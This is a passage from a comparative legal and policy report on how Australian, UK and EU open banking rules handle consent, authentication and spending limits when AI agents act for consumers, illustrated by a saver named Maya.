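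Money-laundering law conflicts more sharply with the CDR, which is supposed to let firms deal with each other without contracts. A bank must establish who a new customer is. It can rely on another firm's identity check only if that firm is itself subject to money-laundering reporting, has a written agreement with the bank and lets the bank keep assessing its procedures. A bank that received an instruction from an unfamiliar initiator would have to identify the customer itself, outside the CDR process.

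Product-distribution rules also assume that the firms know each other. The issuer of a financial product must publish a description of the customers it suits. Distributors must take steps to sell only to those customers and report complaints and possible mis-selling to the issuer. A bank can manage this with brokers it has contracts with, but doing so is much harder when any accredited firm can send it an instruction.

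For payments, it isn't clear where the instruction ends. Richards asks whether a fraud check or a fingerprint confirmation in the bank's app is part of the instruction or the action. The answer would determine which rules apply and how far the Act's separate protection from liability extends.

She sees three possible solutions and objects to each. Regulators could exempt CDR instructions from the other rules, but would then have to explain why those rules are essential everywhere else. The government could copy the protections into the CDR Rules, but firms would then have two sets of obligations for the same action. Banks could refuse instructions from firms they have no contract with, but that would defeat the purpose of helping new competitors, and banks would still have paid to build the system.

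### Two experiments on paper

Two exercises by the Data Standards Body, which writes the CDR's technical standards, support parts of her case. In 2023 it invited lending firms to work through how a customer might send a refinancing application through the CDR. According to Richards, participants could not tell whether this would be a new sales channel or an extension of the existing broker channel. They expected CDR compliance to cost more than the technical work.

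In 2024 it held workshops on switching energy accounts with energy companies, firms that receive CDR data and energy regulators. An energy retailer must get a new customer's explicit, informed consent after disclosing the relevant contract terms. Even if another firm collects that consent, the retailer carries the risk that it is inadequate. The workshops' report found that without protection from this risk, "retailers will not rely on consumer consents to switch plans".

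No customer switched or refinanced in either exercise. Both record what firms expected to happen, and established firms have reasons to stress the obstacles to customers leaving them. The energy result is still the more persuasive of the two, because regulators and would-be competitors also attended. A retailer that won't rely on a consent from another firm's website is unlikely to rely on one that an AI agent collected in conversation three weeks earlier. But the finding was conditional, because retailers wanted legal protection, which a government can provide if it is willing to decide who bears the loss instead.

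### How well the supporters' reply holds up

The government has replied that under the Act a bank can still run its security checks and refuse any instruction it would refuse under its existing practice, according to Ashurst's *Action Initiated?* (2024). The 2020 government inquiry that recommended action initiation also said data holders should remain subject to their other legal duties. It accepted that some industry laws might need review to make switching smoother, according to a summary by the law blog barnoldlaw (2021). Supporters add that people already share passwords so that software can act for them, and that the CDR would be safer than this.

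This answer works well for accounts the customer already has. When she closes an account or moves money between her own accounts, the bank already knows who she is and nobody is selling her anything new. The initiator may still need a financial services licence, which adds a burden but doesn't rule out initiation. The UK requires a licence to initiate payments, and firms do get one.

This reply is much weaker for opening an account. If the bank keeps its usual identity check, the customer has to complete it herself. The agent can still find the product and fill in the form, but it can't move her savings to a better bank without her. The reply also doesn't provide the reporting between issuer and distributor that the product rules require. Richards accepts that simple criteria such as a minimum age could go on a consent screen, and the missing reporting may not matter much for a basic savings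 account, but it would for a mortgage.

The Act's wording is also less reassuring than the government's account of it. The Act penalises a bank that fails to follow a valid instruction if the bank "would ordinarily perform actions of that type", and every retail bank ordinarily opens savings accounts. Whether a bank may refuse a particular request because something about the agent looks wrong will depend on criteria that nobody has yet written into the CDR Rules. Ashurst reported that banks were also concerned that, with an intermediary involved, they would lose information they use to spot fraud, such as the customer's device, internet address and the time of the instruction. The Data Standards Body's draft would attach risk information to each instruction, but when an agent is acting, the device and time might be only those of a server.

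Brazil's example suggests that governments can resolve these conflicts. Its central bank is extending open banking to let people move personal loans between lenders, and wrote the consumer protections into the open banking rule. Only the existing lender has to take part. Richards points out that this was easier because the central bank oversees both open banking and consumer credit, whereas Australia splits the administration of the CDR alone among four bodies.

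So she is probably right about loans and new accounts, but too pessimistic about closing accounts or moving money between them. Her conclusion makes an exception for "the simplest of use cases", and closing an account or moving money is fairly simple. The lack of any declared action doesn't prove her case, because there is another reason for it. Mallesons' *The government announces its plans for the CDR* reports that in 2024 the government said it would not "turn on" actions until the scheme was on a more sustainable footing.

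Australians can authorise payments without the CDR. Through PayTo, part of the country's real-time payment system, a customer can let a firm take payments directly from their account. Richards doubts that CDR payments would add much to it. An Australian agent that moved spare cash would most plausibly use PayTo, under the payment system's rules rather than the CDR's.

### Moving money in the UK

UK law instead started with one action and added others. In basic payment initiation, Maya approves each payment with her bank, so an agent can prepare a transfer but not complete it alone.

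Sweeping goes further by automatically moving money between a person's own accounts, such as from a current account into savings. An order from the UK's competition authority requires the largest banks and building societies to support sweeping free of charge through variable recurring payments (VRPs). A VRP is an open banking permission for repeated payments of varying size within limits the customer has set. Maya's agent needs this permission to move up to £200 at a time into her savings. She confirms it once, and transfers within the limits then go through without her. If she banked with a small building society outside the order, VRPs might not be available.

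Before 2026, VRPs had made little progress beyond sweeping. Banks had no duty to offer them for payments to other people or businesses, and little reason to build them because they could not charge for access. In 2026 the industry launched a commercial scheme, a common set of rules under which banks can receive a fee for giving access. The first payments have gone through, according to the UK government. But the scheme did not yet cover online shopping in July, according to *Payment choice, not cards by default* (Coulson, 2026), a post for the payments company TrueLayer. An agent therefore could not yet use it to buy groceries online.

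The scheme is voluntary, and the government doesn't propose to let the FCA force banks to join. In July it instead proposed giving licensed payment firms a legal right to "lodge a payment mandate" with a bank for a series of payments that the firm would then initiate. The right might cover only banks that offer current accounts, or only those above a certain size. Sweeping would stay free, but banks could charge for other uses.

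A bank that opposed the right could comply with it but charge so much for access that the right was worth little. The government therefore wants the FCA to be able to require fair pricing in commercial schemes and to cap prices if necessary. It is consulting on similar powers over access outside the schemes. These are still proposals, and the same consultation asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by AI agents.

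A right to lodge a mandate would not by itself let an agent shop around. Coulson explains that VRP mandates for shopping currently link a customer to one merchant, but a person who asks an agent to find the cheapest flight doesn't know which airline will be paid. Covering a range of merchants would need a new kind of mandate or guidance from regulators. TrueLayer's admission of this limit is easier to believe than its broader claim that bank payments are ideal for agents, which deserves some caution because the company sells them in competition with cards.

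### Beyond payments in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows actions beyond payments, but only if ministers make regulations for them. Under section 2(4), fully in force since August 2025, regulations can let an authorised person take "action that the customer could take" in relation to a data holder's goods, services or digital content. The Act's explanatory notes give making a payment and negotiating a better deal as examples. Closing an account or changing an energy tariff would also fit that wording.

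Regulations probably could not let Maya's agent open an account with a new bank. The action must concern a firm that is, or has been, a data holder in relation to the customer's data, and a bank that Maya has never used has no data about her. Regulations could let her agent negotiate the savings rate with her present bank, or close the account if that failed. Australia's Act has no such limit, and the Data Standards Body's draft includes a category of actions for consumers who have no existing relationship with the firm.

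The UK Act also sets no fixed line between instruction and action. Ministers can make regulations on who may act for customers, how they must do so and when a data holder may refuse. This gives them room to avoid the conflicts that Richards describes, industry by industry, but doesn't remove those conflicts, because British banks must also identify new customers and control how their products reach people. The government's plans for open banking under the Act cover account data and payments, so this broader power remains untested.

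### Payments and little else in the EU

PSD2 lets licensed firms initiate payments, but it has no equivalent of the UK's requirement on sweeping, which came from a British competition order. Banks generally ask for strong customer authentication on each payment. They can make exceptions, such as for payees the customer has marked as trusted, but an agent's provider can't require them to. An agent in Munich can work out that its user has €150 to spare and set up the transfer, but the user will usually have to approve it on a phone.

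FIDA, which the European Commission now plans to withdraw, would not have changed this. It covered only reading data, so a firm could not have used it to sell a customer's fund or cancel a policy. The EU's other portability rights also cover only data. For example, the Data Act could let a company's agent see a customer's heat pump readings, but it would not give the company a right to change the customer's electricity contract. To act on anything beyond payments, an agent in the EU needs either an agreement with the firm that holds the account or the customer's own login, which brings its own problems.

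### Maya's savings in each place

The table shows what the provider of Maya's agent could do if she lived under each regime and the agent had found a better savings rate at another bank.

| Task | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her accounts | Yes, through an accredited firm | Yes, for payment accounts | Yes, for payment accounts |
| Sweep spare cash into her savings | Not through the CDR, but perhaps through PayTo | Yes, without approving each transfer, if her bank supports it | It can start each transfer, but she will usually have to approve it |
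| Open the new savings account | No, though a minister could allow it under the 2024 Act | No, and the 2025 Act probably doesn't extend to it | No |
| Close the old savings account | No, though a minister could allow it under the 2024 Act | No, though regulations under the 2025 Act could allow it | No |

The UK and EU entries cover only payment accounts, which excludes some savings accounts, particularly those that lock money away or allow withdrawals only to one linked account. Her agent might then be able to put money into her savings through open banking but not see the balance or take the money out. Australia's scheme includes savings accounts, so an agent there could read more of her finances but do less with them.

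To get the better rate, Maya would have to do much of the work herself wherever she lived. The agent could compare the accounts and perhaps fill in the application, if the new bank had agreed to this. She would have to accept the contract and pass the identity check. In the UK she could then approve a new sweeping permission, and her spare cash would start going to the new bank. She would have to move the money already in the old account herself. She would also have to close that account, because the UK's Current Account Switch Service, in which the new bank closes the old account, doesn't cover savings.

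## Does consent given in advance cover what an agent does later?

Consent given in advance can cover later acts if they are of the kind the person agreed to. UK and EU payments law lets a payer consent to a series of payments at once, and in Australia one approval can let a firm collect bank data for up to a year. Consent is harder to apply to an AI agent because nobody knows at the time of approval which steps it will choose. The agent will soon need to do something that a narrow description of those steps doesn't cover, but a description broad enough to cover everything tells the person very little.

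### Australia's six tests

Under the CDR Rules, a consumer's consent to a third party must be voluntary, express, informed, specific as to purpose, time-limited and easily withdrawn. Suppose Maya lives in Australia and an accredited firm offers her an agent that looks for savings. In March she taps a button to share her balances and transactions for twelve months, the longest period the Rules normally allow an individual. Her consent is voluntary, express and time-limited.

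The tests on information and purpose are harder to meet. In June the agent notices that Maya's electricity payments are high and uses her transactions to estimate whether another plan would be cheaper. If the firm described its service as finding savings in her regular bills, she asked for this comparison. If it described the service as helping her put money aside each month, comparing energy plans is probably a new use that needs a new consent. A broader description, such as "help with your money", could cover both uses but is hard to call specific.

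The separate data minimisation principle limits the firm to the data and uses reasonably needed for the service Maya requested. The *Explanatory Statement* (Assistant Treasurer and Minister for Financial Services, 2024) describes this as an objective test, based on what a reasonable and informed person would think necessary. Data that is merely useful to the firm doesn't qualify. This matters for an agent with an open-ended goal, because almost any data might prove useful to it. Maya's saved payees could help it spot a forgotten subscription, but the firm would struggle to show that an agent looking for savings needs the full list.

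The 2024 amendments made consent quicker to give. Firms need separate consents to collect a consumer's data, use it and disclose it to others, but they can now ask for all three in one request that the consumer accepts with a single action. They can also pre-select the data types, uses, recipients and duration that the service needs. The consumer must then accept the whole package or go without the service. Firms must still identify each consent separately and explain why it is needed. The single action cannot also cover consent to direct marketing or to de-identifying the data for other uses.

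This is a sensible simplification for a fixed budgeting app, since there is little point in letting a customer untick data the app can't work without. With an agent, the firm has to decide when it asks for consent what data the agent will need months afterwards. The firm is therefore tempted to ask for more than the agent needs, and the main check on that is the firm's own explanation, which a regulator may examine later.

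The amendments also extended data minimisation to disclosure and required firms to tell consumers, when asking for consent, about the supporting parties that may access their data. Firms had a year to update their systems for this. The notice requirement works well for a company with a settled list of suppliers but badly for an agent that picks helper agents as it goes, because the firm cannot name helpers the agent has not yet chosen. A firm could restrict the agent to a fixed set of helpers and list them all, which would also make the service easier to supervise.

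### The bank's separate screen

After Maya consents to the third party, her bank asks her for a separate authorisation. Its screen shows who wants the data, which types of data and for how long. The Rules stop the bank from adding requirements to this step, offering alternative services or giving her extra information, because a bank could otherwise use the screen to frighten customers away from competitors. They would also stop a well-meaning bank from warning her that an AI model will decide what to do with the data.

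The authorisation covers the data and the period but doesn't record the purpose Maya agreed with the third party, so the bank cannot tell whether the agent is using her transactions to find savings or to compare energy plans. The token works in both cases, so a request can be valid at the bank even though the use of the data breaches her consent. Only the accredited firm can notice the breach at the time.

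These tests apply only to data. The Rules contain no equivalent test for a consumer's request to have an agent close an account or make a payment, because no minister has declared any action under the 2024 Act.

### Consent to a series of payments

Under regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent before the payment or, if they have agreed this with the bank, afterwards. They must use the form and procedure agreed with the bank, and can consent through a payment initiation firm. Article 64 of PSD2 has the same basic rule for the EU.

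The basic law of consent doesn't require a person to be present when each payment leaves the account. If Maya approves a permission in March to sweep money into her savings account, with a limit of £200 per transfer, a £150 transfer in June is part of the series she consented to. She hasn't consented to a £2,000 transfer, or to one that goes to an account at a different bank.

Regulation 67 is mainly a test of the form of consent, not of whether Maya understood the arrangement or would have agreed to this transfer if asked. Suppose the agent moves £200 the day before her rent is due. She would say that the money wasn't spare, but the payment was probably authorised because it went to the right account and was within the limit. Her complaint would be against the agent's provider for misjudging her instruction, which is a separate question from whether the bank had permission to pay.

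Other rules do cover customers' understanding. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good results for their ordinary customers, including by communicating in ways they can understand. Mills expects firms to find it harder to show that a customer gave informed consent as customers delegate more decisions to AI.

The law also bars a payment initiation firm from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction that the payer gave it. If Maya set only a maximum and the agent chose £150, the natural reading is that the agent filled in a detail she had left open, as variable recurring payments require. If the agent replaced her savings account with a better one elsewhere, it changed the payee.

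The position is less clear if the agent itself presses "approve". People can authorise other people to consent for them, for example through a power of attorney, but an AI system has no legal personality, as Mills notes, citing the Law Commission. The agent's click therefore has legal effect only if the law treats it as Maya's. If her contract with the bank requires her to approve payments personally with her fingerprint, software that bypasses this step hasn't followed the agreed procedure, even if she was happy for it to do so.

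### Two meanings of "explicit consent"

A payment firm also needs a customer's "explicit consent" before it accesses account data to provide its service. The GDPR uses the same phrase with a different meaning. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in 2020 guidelines that explicit consent in payments law is a contractual requirement. The customer must know which data the firm will process and for what purpose, and must specifically agree to those terms.

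Consent is one of several legal grounds for handling personal data under the GDPR. A person must give it freely, specifically, with adequate information and by a clear action, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. A budgeting firm normally relies on a different ground, that it needs the data to perform its contract with the customer. So when Maya taps "agree", she may be accepting a payment firm's terms without giving GDPR consent.

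The contract ground covers only processing that the service needs, so if the agent starts using Maya's transactions for something she didn't ask for, the provider can't rely on her original tap as a general permission. Transactions can also reveal a trade union subscription, a donation to a mosque or regular payments to a fertility clinic. A firm that sets out to draw conclusions about someone's health or beliefs will normally need GDPR explicit consent. A fixed app can be built not to draw such conclusions, but an agent that reads every transaction to understand Maya's finances might draw them anyway.

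Data protection law also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, says that a processor acting outside its authority may become a controller and take on primary liability. A company that supplies an agent to a bank might therefore start as a processor and become a controller if the agent uses personal data in a way the bank never instructed.

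### Why strong customer authentication supposes a person

Consent and authentication are separate steps in law. The Payment Services Regulations' *Introductory provisions* (2024) define authentication as a procedure for verifying a user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, such as a card. A bank could know who Maya is and still lack her consent to a payment.

In practice the rules connect authentication and consent. According to the technical standards that the FCA (2020) adopted, authentication should ensure that the user is legitimate "and therefore is giving consent" through normal use of their security credentials. The reasoning is that only Maya has her phone and her fingerprint, so if both are used, she is there and wants the payment.

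An agent breaks this inference in two ways. If it acts alone, nobody is there to supply the fingerprint. If Maya has given it her password and access to the codes on her phone, the bank receives everything it expects, but this shows only that she trusted the software at some earlier time, not that she wants the payment.

Strong customer authentication (SCA) applies when a payer accesses an account online, initiates an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For online payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, which the payer must be able to see. This protects against a criminal who changes the account number after the payer approves the payment. It also means an ordinary approval cannot cover a payment whose amount or payee the agent has yet to choose.

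### Paying when nobody is there

The standards let a bank skip SCA in some cases. The table gives the main exemptions that could help an agent, with the EU's figures.

| Exemption | When the bank can skip SCA | Use to an agent that moves spare cash |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring payments | The amount and payee are the same each time, and the customer authenticated the series at the start | Little, because the amount changes |
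| Trusted payees | The customer has added the payee to a list at the bank, using SCA to do so | Good for an existing savings account, but she must add any new one herself |
| Own accounts at one bank | Both accounts belong to the same person | Good, unless another bank has the better rate |
| Small payments | Up to €30 each, until they reach €100 in total or five in a row since the last SCA | A few small transfers |
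| Low fraud risk | Up to €500, if the bank's fraud rate is low enough and the payment looks normal | Uncertain, since an agent's payments may look unusual |

To skip SCA on transfers of up to €500 under the last exemption, a bank must keep fraud on such payments to no more than 0.005% of their value, which gives it a good reason not to experiment with unfamiliar software.

The *Customer Experience Guidelines* from the UK's Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE) leave the decision to apply an exemption entirely to the bank. An agent that depends on exemptions may therefore run without interruption at one bank but have to wait for the customer's fingerprint at another.

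Variable recurring payments make advance consent more dependable. The customer goes through strong customer authentication (SCA) when setting up the permission. For later payments, either an exemption from SCA applies or the payment firm carries out the authentication for the bank. The original approval therefore covers payments that vary in size and timing, which the exemption for fixed recurring payments doesn't allow.

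When a payee collects a payment, as a gym does with a monthly card fee, the customer doesn't initiate it, so SCA normally applies only when she sets up the arrangement. An agent's provider could make itself the payee, collecting money from Maya under a standing arrangement and then paying the airline or shop itself. This could be convenient, but her bank would see only a payment to the provider, and she would have consented to the provider's terms rather than to the purchase.

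UK regulators have already reduced how often a person must authenticate to let a third party read their data. Customers used to have to do so with their bank every 90 days to keep the connection. FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking* reports that the FCA dropped this requirement because the friction made customers more likely to abandon the service. Strong customer authentication (SCA) still applies when the customer first connects an account. The change, part of the FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* (2021), leaves the third party to check periodically that the customer still wants the connection.

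### What the reforms would change

Mills lists the EU among the places already dealing with agent authorisation, through the AI Act and PSD3. Lawyers describe more modest changes to SCA. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR) clarifies when SCA is necessary, including for payments that merchants collect. Zammit and Savona report that the PSR keeps the core multi-factor requirement and clarifies the exemptions for trusted payees, low-value payments and low fraud risk.

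Clearer exemptions would help an agent's provider predict when a bank might let a payment through, but wouldn't by themselves give the provider a right to an exemption. The provider also has no automatic right to use delegated authentication, which Zammit and Savona describe as a merchant or other third party applying SCA in the bank's place. The final compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires an outsourcing agreement with the payment provider when a technical company provides and verifies the factors. Under such an agreement, an assistant on Maya's phone might check her fingerprint for her bank. She wouldn't have to open the bank's app, but she would still have to put her finger on the phone, and the agent wouldn't gain authority to pay while she is asleep.

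The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that payment providers will have to offer customers spending limits. These could help Maya more than a refined exemption, because she could set a cap at her bank on what any approval can cost her.

The UK is making a bigger change to the form of the rules, though not yet to their content. The government has committed to revoking the SCA provisions in the Payment Services Regulations, and the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* explains that the FCA will move parts of the technical standards into its own rules and guidance, with the aim of focusing on outcomes. An outcomes-based rule could, for example, let a bank accept strong proof that Maya set an agent's limits instead of proof that she approved each payment. The UK government cites a review that found SCA had cut fraud but had also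 created burdensome friction for customers. The FCA would be trying to reduce that friction while keeping fraud down, though some of the friction probably caused the fall in fraud.

In question 15 of its July consultation, the Treasury asks how payments regulation needs to adapt to agents, including on authentication, consent, and liability for unauthorised payments, but it doesn't propose an answer. Authentication seems to need more work than consent, because regulation 67 already lets a customer consent to a series of payments. Parliament could leave the regulation alone while the FCA decided what evidence of that consent a bank may rely on. Lawmakers would need to change regulation 67 only if they wanted payments law to cover whether the agent had respected the customer's purpose as well as her limits.

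Outside the consultation, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' transactions. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* argues for building agent standards on open banking and for establishing identity, mandate, consent and revocability first. GoCardless sells open banking payments, so it has a commercial interest in that route, but its list is close to the minimum conditions Mills recommended to the FCA. Those include valid instructions, mandates that a firm can verify, and a link between the agent and the person behind it.

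### Is the approval click too narrow?

Mills claims that open banking consent "cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks" because, in retail finance, the customer initiates a transaction, then the firm authenticates the customer and carries it out. A highly autonomous agent reverses that order, so a firm receiving its request needs to check its authority at that moment without calling the customer back.

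Existing law already allows customers to approve payments in advance, as they have done for decades. Direct debits let a utility company take different amounts each month, and Maya's variable recurring payment permission lets her agent choose the amount and the day for six months on one approval. A gap of "days or weeks" between approval and payment therefore cannot be the obstacle to advance consent.

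This reply works for narrow tasks because the customer can describe the whole task in advance. A sweeping permission names the payee, caps the amounts and has one purpose, and the bank can check most of this without knowing why the agent chose a particular day to move the money. The reply stops working when the customer wants the agent to make the choice. If Maya asks it to find and open the best savings account, she can't name the payee in advance, and no number describes "best". The delay between approval and action matters because circumstances can change, but the larger difficulty is how much she has left for the agent to decide.

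Mills is therefore right about wide goals but too pessimistic about repeated tasks. A more accurate claim would be that open banking consent cannot accommodate an agent with discretion over whom to deal with and what to buy.

Finance has a model for that kind of discretion. An investor can let a portfolio manager choose and trade shares for years without approving each trade. The investor's agreement is very general, and the law compensates by regulating the manager, who must establish that the service suits the client, act in the client's best interests and report regularly. Open banking gives the third party a narrow permission and regulates its judgement much less. No consent screen could describe all of an agent's decisions in advance, so if an agent is going to have a manager's freedom, there is a strong case for giving its provider some of a manager's duties.

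Some in the industry want fewer approvals as well as broader ones. The Paypers' *Powering agentic AI in financial services from open banking to smart data* argues that an agent searching for insurance might need data from dozens of firms, and that separate authentication with each would defeat the purpose of having an agent. It proposes that the consumer authenticate once and give the agent a standing, revocable consent that works across services. This would solve the problem of repeated authentication, but it would also remove chances for her to notice a mistake, so one bad approval could give access to every account she has.

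Banks would also have to accept such a consent. Freshfields asks whether the Consumer Duty effectively requires firms to take steps to accommodate autonomous payments when their customers want them. If it does, a bank that requires a fingerprint for every payment an agent makes might have to justify doing so. If it doesn't, a consent can be legally valid but useless to the customer because the bank won't act on it.

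### What people understand when they approve

The legal tests assume a person who reads the request and understands it. In a Yonder survey for the Mills Review, 60% could not correctly say what protection they have when a general-purpose AI tool gives them financial advice. They either didn't know or believed they had some, although there is no formal route to redress. Yonder surveyed an online panel between 21 and 29 April 2026, with quotas for characteristics such as age, region and internet ability.

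Only about 13% of respondents said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, rising to 36% among those already using AI for personal finance. Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 21% trusted it to handle personal information responsibly. So a person can find an agent's explanation of a permission clear and still distrust what the provider will do with the data.

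FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March 2026, with participants of varied ages, financial confidence and familiarity with technology. Many assumed that safeguards were already in place, though they had little idea what regulation covers. This is a problem for informed consent because people who think a regulator has checked the agent have less reason to read the consent screen. But the focus groups and the survey tested reactions to imagined products, so they don't show whether people understand a real consent screen or what they do when one appears.

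Australia's Data Standards Body has tested prototype consent screens with consumers since the scheme's early days, mostly in small, moderated sessions. These sessions can reveal a confusing label or a missing explanation that designers can fix before launch. They can't reliably measure how much of the public would understand the screens, because the samples are small and people pay more attention when a researcher is watching. The 2024 changes are based on the sensible idea that fewer taps and shorter text will help. Showing that a single tap leaves people better informed, and doesn't only save them time, would take a larger trial in which they later have to say what they agreed to.

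*Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Like a connection screen, Android at that time asked for everything at once during installation, and users had to accept the whole list or go without the app. The study is old and the phone system has since changed, but its results are a reason for caution about Australia's pre-selected, all-or-nothing consent.

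### When people approve too often

An agent's provider could ask for approval each time instead of relying on one early approval, but evidence from coding agents suggests that people soon stop reviewing the requests. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its requests for permission to take actions such as editing a file or running a command, a result Anthropic described as approval fatigue.

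The 93% approval rate covers all requests, so it doesn't measure how often users approve harmful ones. If 20 of 1,000 requests go beyond what the user wanted, the 70 that the user refuses could include all 20 or none of them. Measuring the quality of consent would mean planting unsuitable requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the unsuitable ones users catch. Coding also differs from banking because its users are mostly technical and can often undo a mistake, which is harder with money.

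Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. One reading is that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to the observer's role than to inattention. That works when the person is at the keyboard, but Maya isn't watching when her agent moves money at three in the morning.

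Design also matters. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. In both browsers, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software or phishing. The browsers had different users, so the gap isn't all due to design, but people don't ignore every warning, and they are more likely to stop when a warning is rare and the danger is clear.

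Asking Maya to approve every action by her agent would be absurd for data requests but reasonable for payments. UK and EU standards let a third party fetch account data up to four times a day without the customer requesting it. Over six months, that allows more than 700 requests per bank, or nearly 3,000 if the agent monitors four banks. With limits of £200 per transfer and £500 per month, the agent could move the full £3,000 into savings in 18 transfers, which would require about three approvals a month. She could probably give each of those proper attention, and she would almost certainly notice a request to open an account at a bank she had never used.

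## How exactly can limits be set in today's data-sharing systems?

Maya could approve three transfers a month herself, but she wants an agent so that she can set limits once and stop watching. In each country, her bank can enforce a limit only if the technical standards have a field for it. Otherwise, she relies on the third party to keep to the limit, and the law usually requires it to do so.

### Data clusters in Australia

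Australia's standards sort banking data into clusters, which are named groups of related data such as "Transaction details" or "Saved payees". The Data Standards Body requires third parties and banks to use the same names, so customers see matching descriptions from both. Each cluster corresponds to an authorisation scope, a code the bank's interface uses to identify which data a token covers.

A bank cannot share only part of a data cluster, according to *Authorisation scopes*, a Consumer Data Right help page for firms in the scheme. Even if Maya's agent only needs to know when she pays her rent, it receives the details of every transaction in the accounts she shares. The firm receiving the data should then delete what it doesn't need.

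The law addresses this problem through the data minimisation principle. Under rule 1.8 of the CDR Rules, the principle also bars a firm from seeking data from a longer period than the service reasonably needs. In August 2026, the Australian Government's register still listed the March 2025 version of the Rules as the latest.

The bank can't apply this test, because it doesn't know what service Maya asked for. It must hand over the required data she has authorised, and can refuse only on a few grounds, such as preventing financial abuse or protecting its systems. The scopes also describe types of data, not dates, so a firm that needs one year of transactions but requests two will normally get two. Non-bank lenders are an exception, because the final rules kept the draft's two-year limit, down from seven years, according to *Government finalises Consumer Data Right rules for non-bank lenders*,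 from the finance industry association AFIA.

The firm may let Maya choose among the clusters or present a pre-selected package. Either way, she can limit which accounts she shares when she reaches her bank's screen.

The Rules also protect other people who appear in Maya's data. Suppose her flatmate sends her half the rent each month. A firm may not ask Maya for consent to build a profile of him, although it may work out how he deals with her if the service needs that. The bank doesn't enforce this, because his payments are in the same cluster as her other transactions. An AI model that reads all the transactions could easily infer things about him that nobody asked it to.

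### Permission codes and dates in the UK

The UK's standard, maintained by Open Banking Limited (formerly the Open Banking Implementation Entity), divides data more finely. A third party requests access by listing permission codes, such as ReadBalances for balances and ReadDirectDebits for direct debits. Incoming and outgoing transactions have separate codes, so Maya could let an agent see her spending without her salary. Some codes come in "basic" and "detail" versions. With basic access to transactions, the agent would see that £900 left her account on the first of the month but not who received it.

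Customers rarely see the codes. Open Banking's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) explains that the UK also groups data into clusters with plain names such as "Your Account Transactions", but only to help people understand the request. The codes set the limit, and each one gives access to all its data elements. Neither country's standard lets Maya share only her electricity payments.

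In the UK, Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile* also allows a permission to include an expiry date and the dates of the earliest and latest transactions the third party may see. The bank must keep the third party within that range. All three dates are optional. Without an expiry date, a UK read permission can last indefinitely, whereas an individual's consent in Australia lasts at most twelve months. The bank may not add a date, because that would change what the customer agreed with the third party. At the bank, Maya picks the accounts and then accepts or rejects the rest of the permission as a whole. As in Australia, the bank has no record of what the data is for.

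An enforced limit can mislead an agent that doesn't know about it. If the agent asks for five years of transactions and Maya has shared only one, Open Banking's *Transactions* requires the bank to return the year she shared. The standard says that missing transactions don't mean there were none, and it allows but doesn't require the bank to state which dates its answer covers. An agent that ignored the dates could tell Maya that she had never paid an insurer she had paid two years ago.

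### Several standards in the EU

PSD2 requires banks to provide access but doesn't prescribe a single format. Many European banks use a standard from the Berlin Group, an industry body, while France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia have their own standards. The Berlin Group's format divides access into broad categories, mainly account details, balances and transactions. It also records whether access is one-off or recurring and how many times a day the third party may use it.

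Banks that follow a standard can still differ in practice. At Haitong, a bank based in Lisbon, a third party with recurring access can read transactions more than 90 days old only in the first ten minutes after the permission becomes valid. After that, it can read only the last 90 days. finAPI's *How to access transactions older than 90 days (from current date)* describes a different method, which allows one retrieval of the older history each time the customer authenticates. finAPI, a software supplier, built this method itself because the Berlin Group sets no official requirement. An agent that does not collect a year of history in the first ten minutes may have to ask the customer to authenticate again.

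For read access, the division of responsibility looks like this.

| Limit | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accounts | Bank enforces | Bank enforces | Bank enforces |
| Which types of data | Bank enforces, by whole cluster | Bank enforces, by permission code | Bank enforces, in its interface's categories |
| How far back | Third party's duty, within any legal maximum | Bank enforces, if the permission includes dates | Often the interface's own cut-off, such as 90 days |
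| What the data is for | Third party's duty | Third party's duty | Third party's duty |

### The fields of a UK payment permission

Payments need tighter limits than data, and the UK's variable recurring payments (VRPs) have the most detailed limits of the three regimes. In the EU, a customer's approval usually covers only a single payment.

The access token for a VRP carries little more detail than the word "payments". Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* explains that OAuth 2.0 has no standard way to express a detailed limit, such as a particular amount on a particular date, a gap that newer formats for agents also try to fill. The UK uses a separate consent record, which the third party creates at the bank and the customer confirms there. The bank checks every later payment against this record.

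Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* sets out the fields in this record. Suppose Maya sets up her permission on 10 March.

| Field | How it works | Maya's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Payee account | Compulsory for sweeping, and fixed | Her savings account |
| Maximum per payment | Compulsory | £200 |
| Maximum per period | At least one, for a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year | £500 a month and £3,000 a half-year, counted from 10 March |
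| Start date | Optional, and can't be in the past | 10 March |
| End date | Optional; if blank, the permission has no end | 9 September |
| Type of payment | Sweeping or other | Sweeping |
| Authentication | Whether she must authenticate each payment | Not required |

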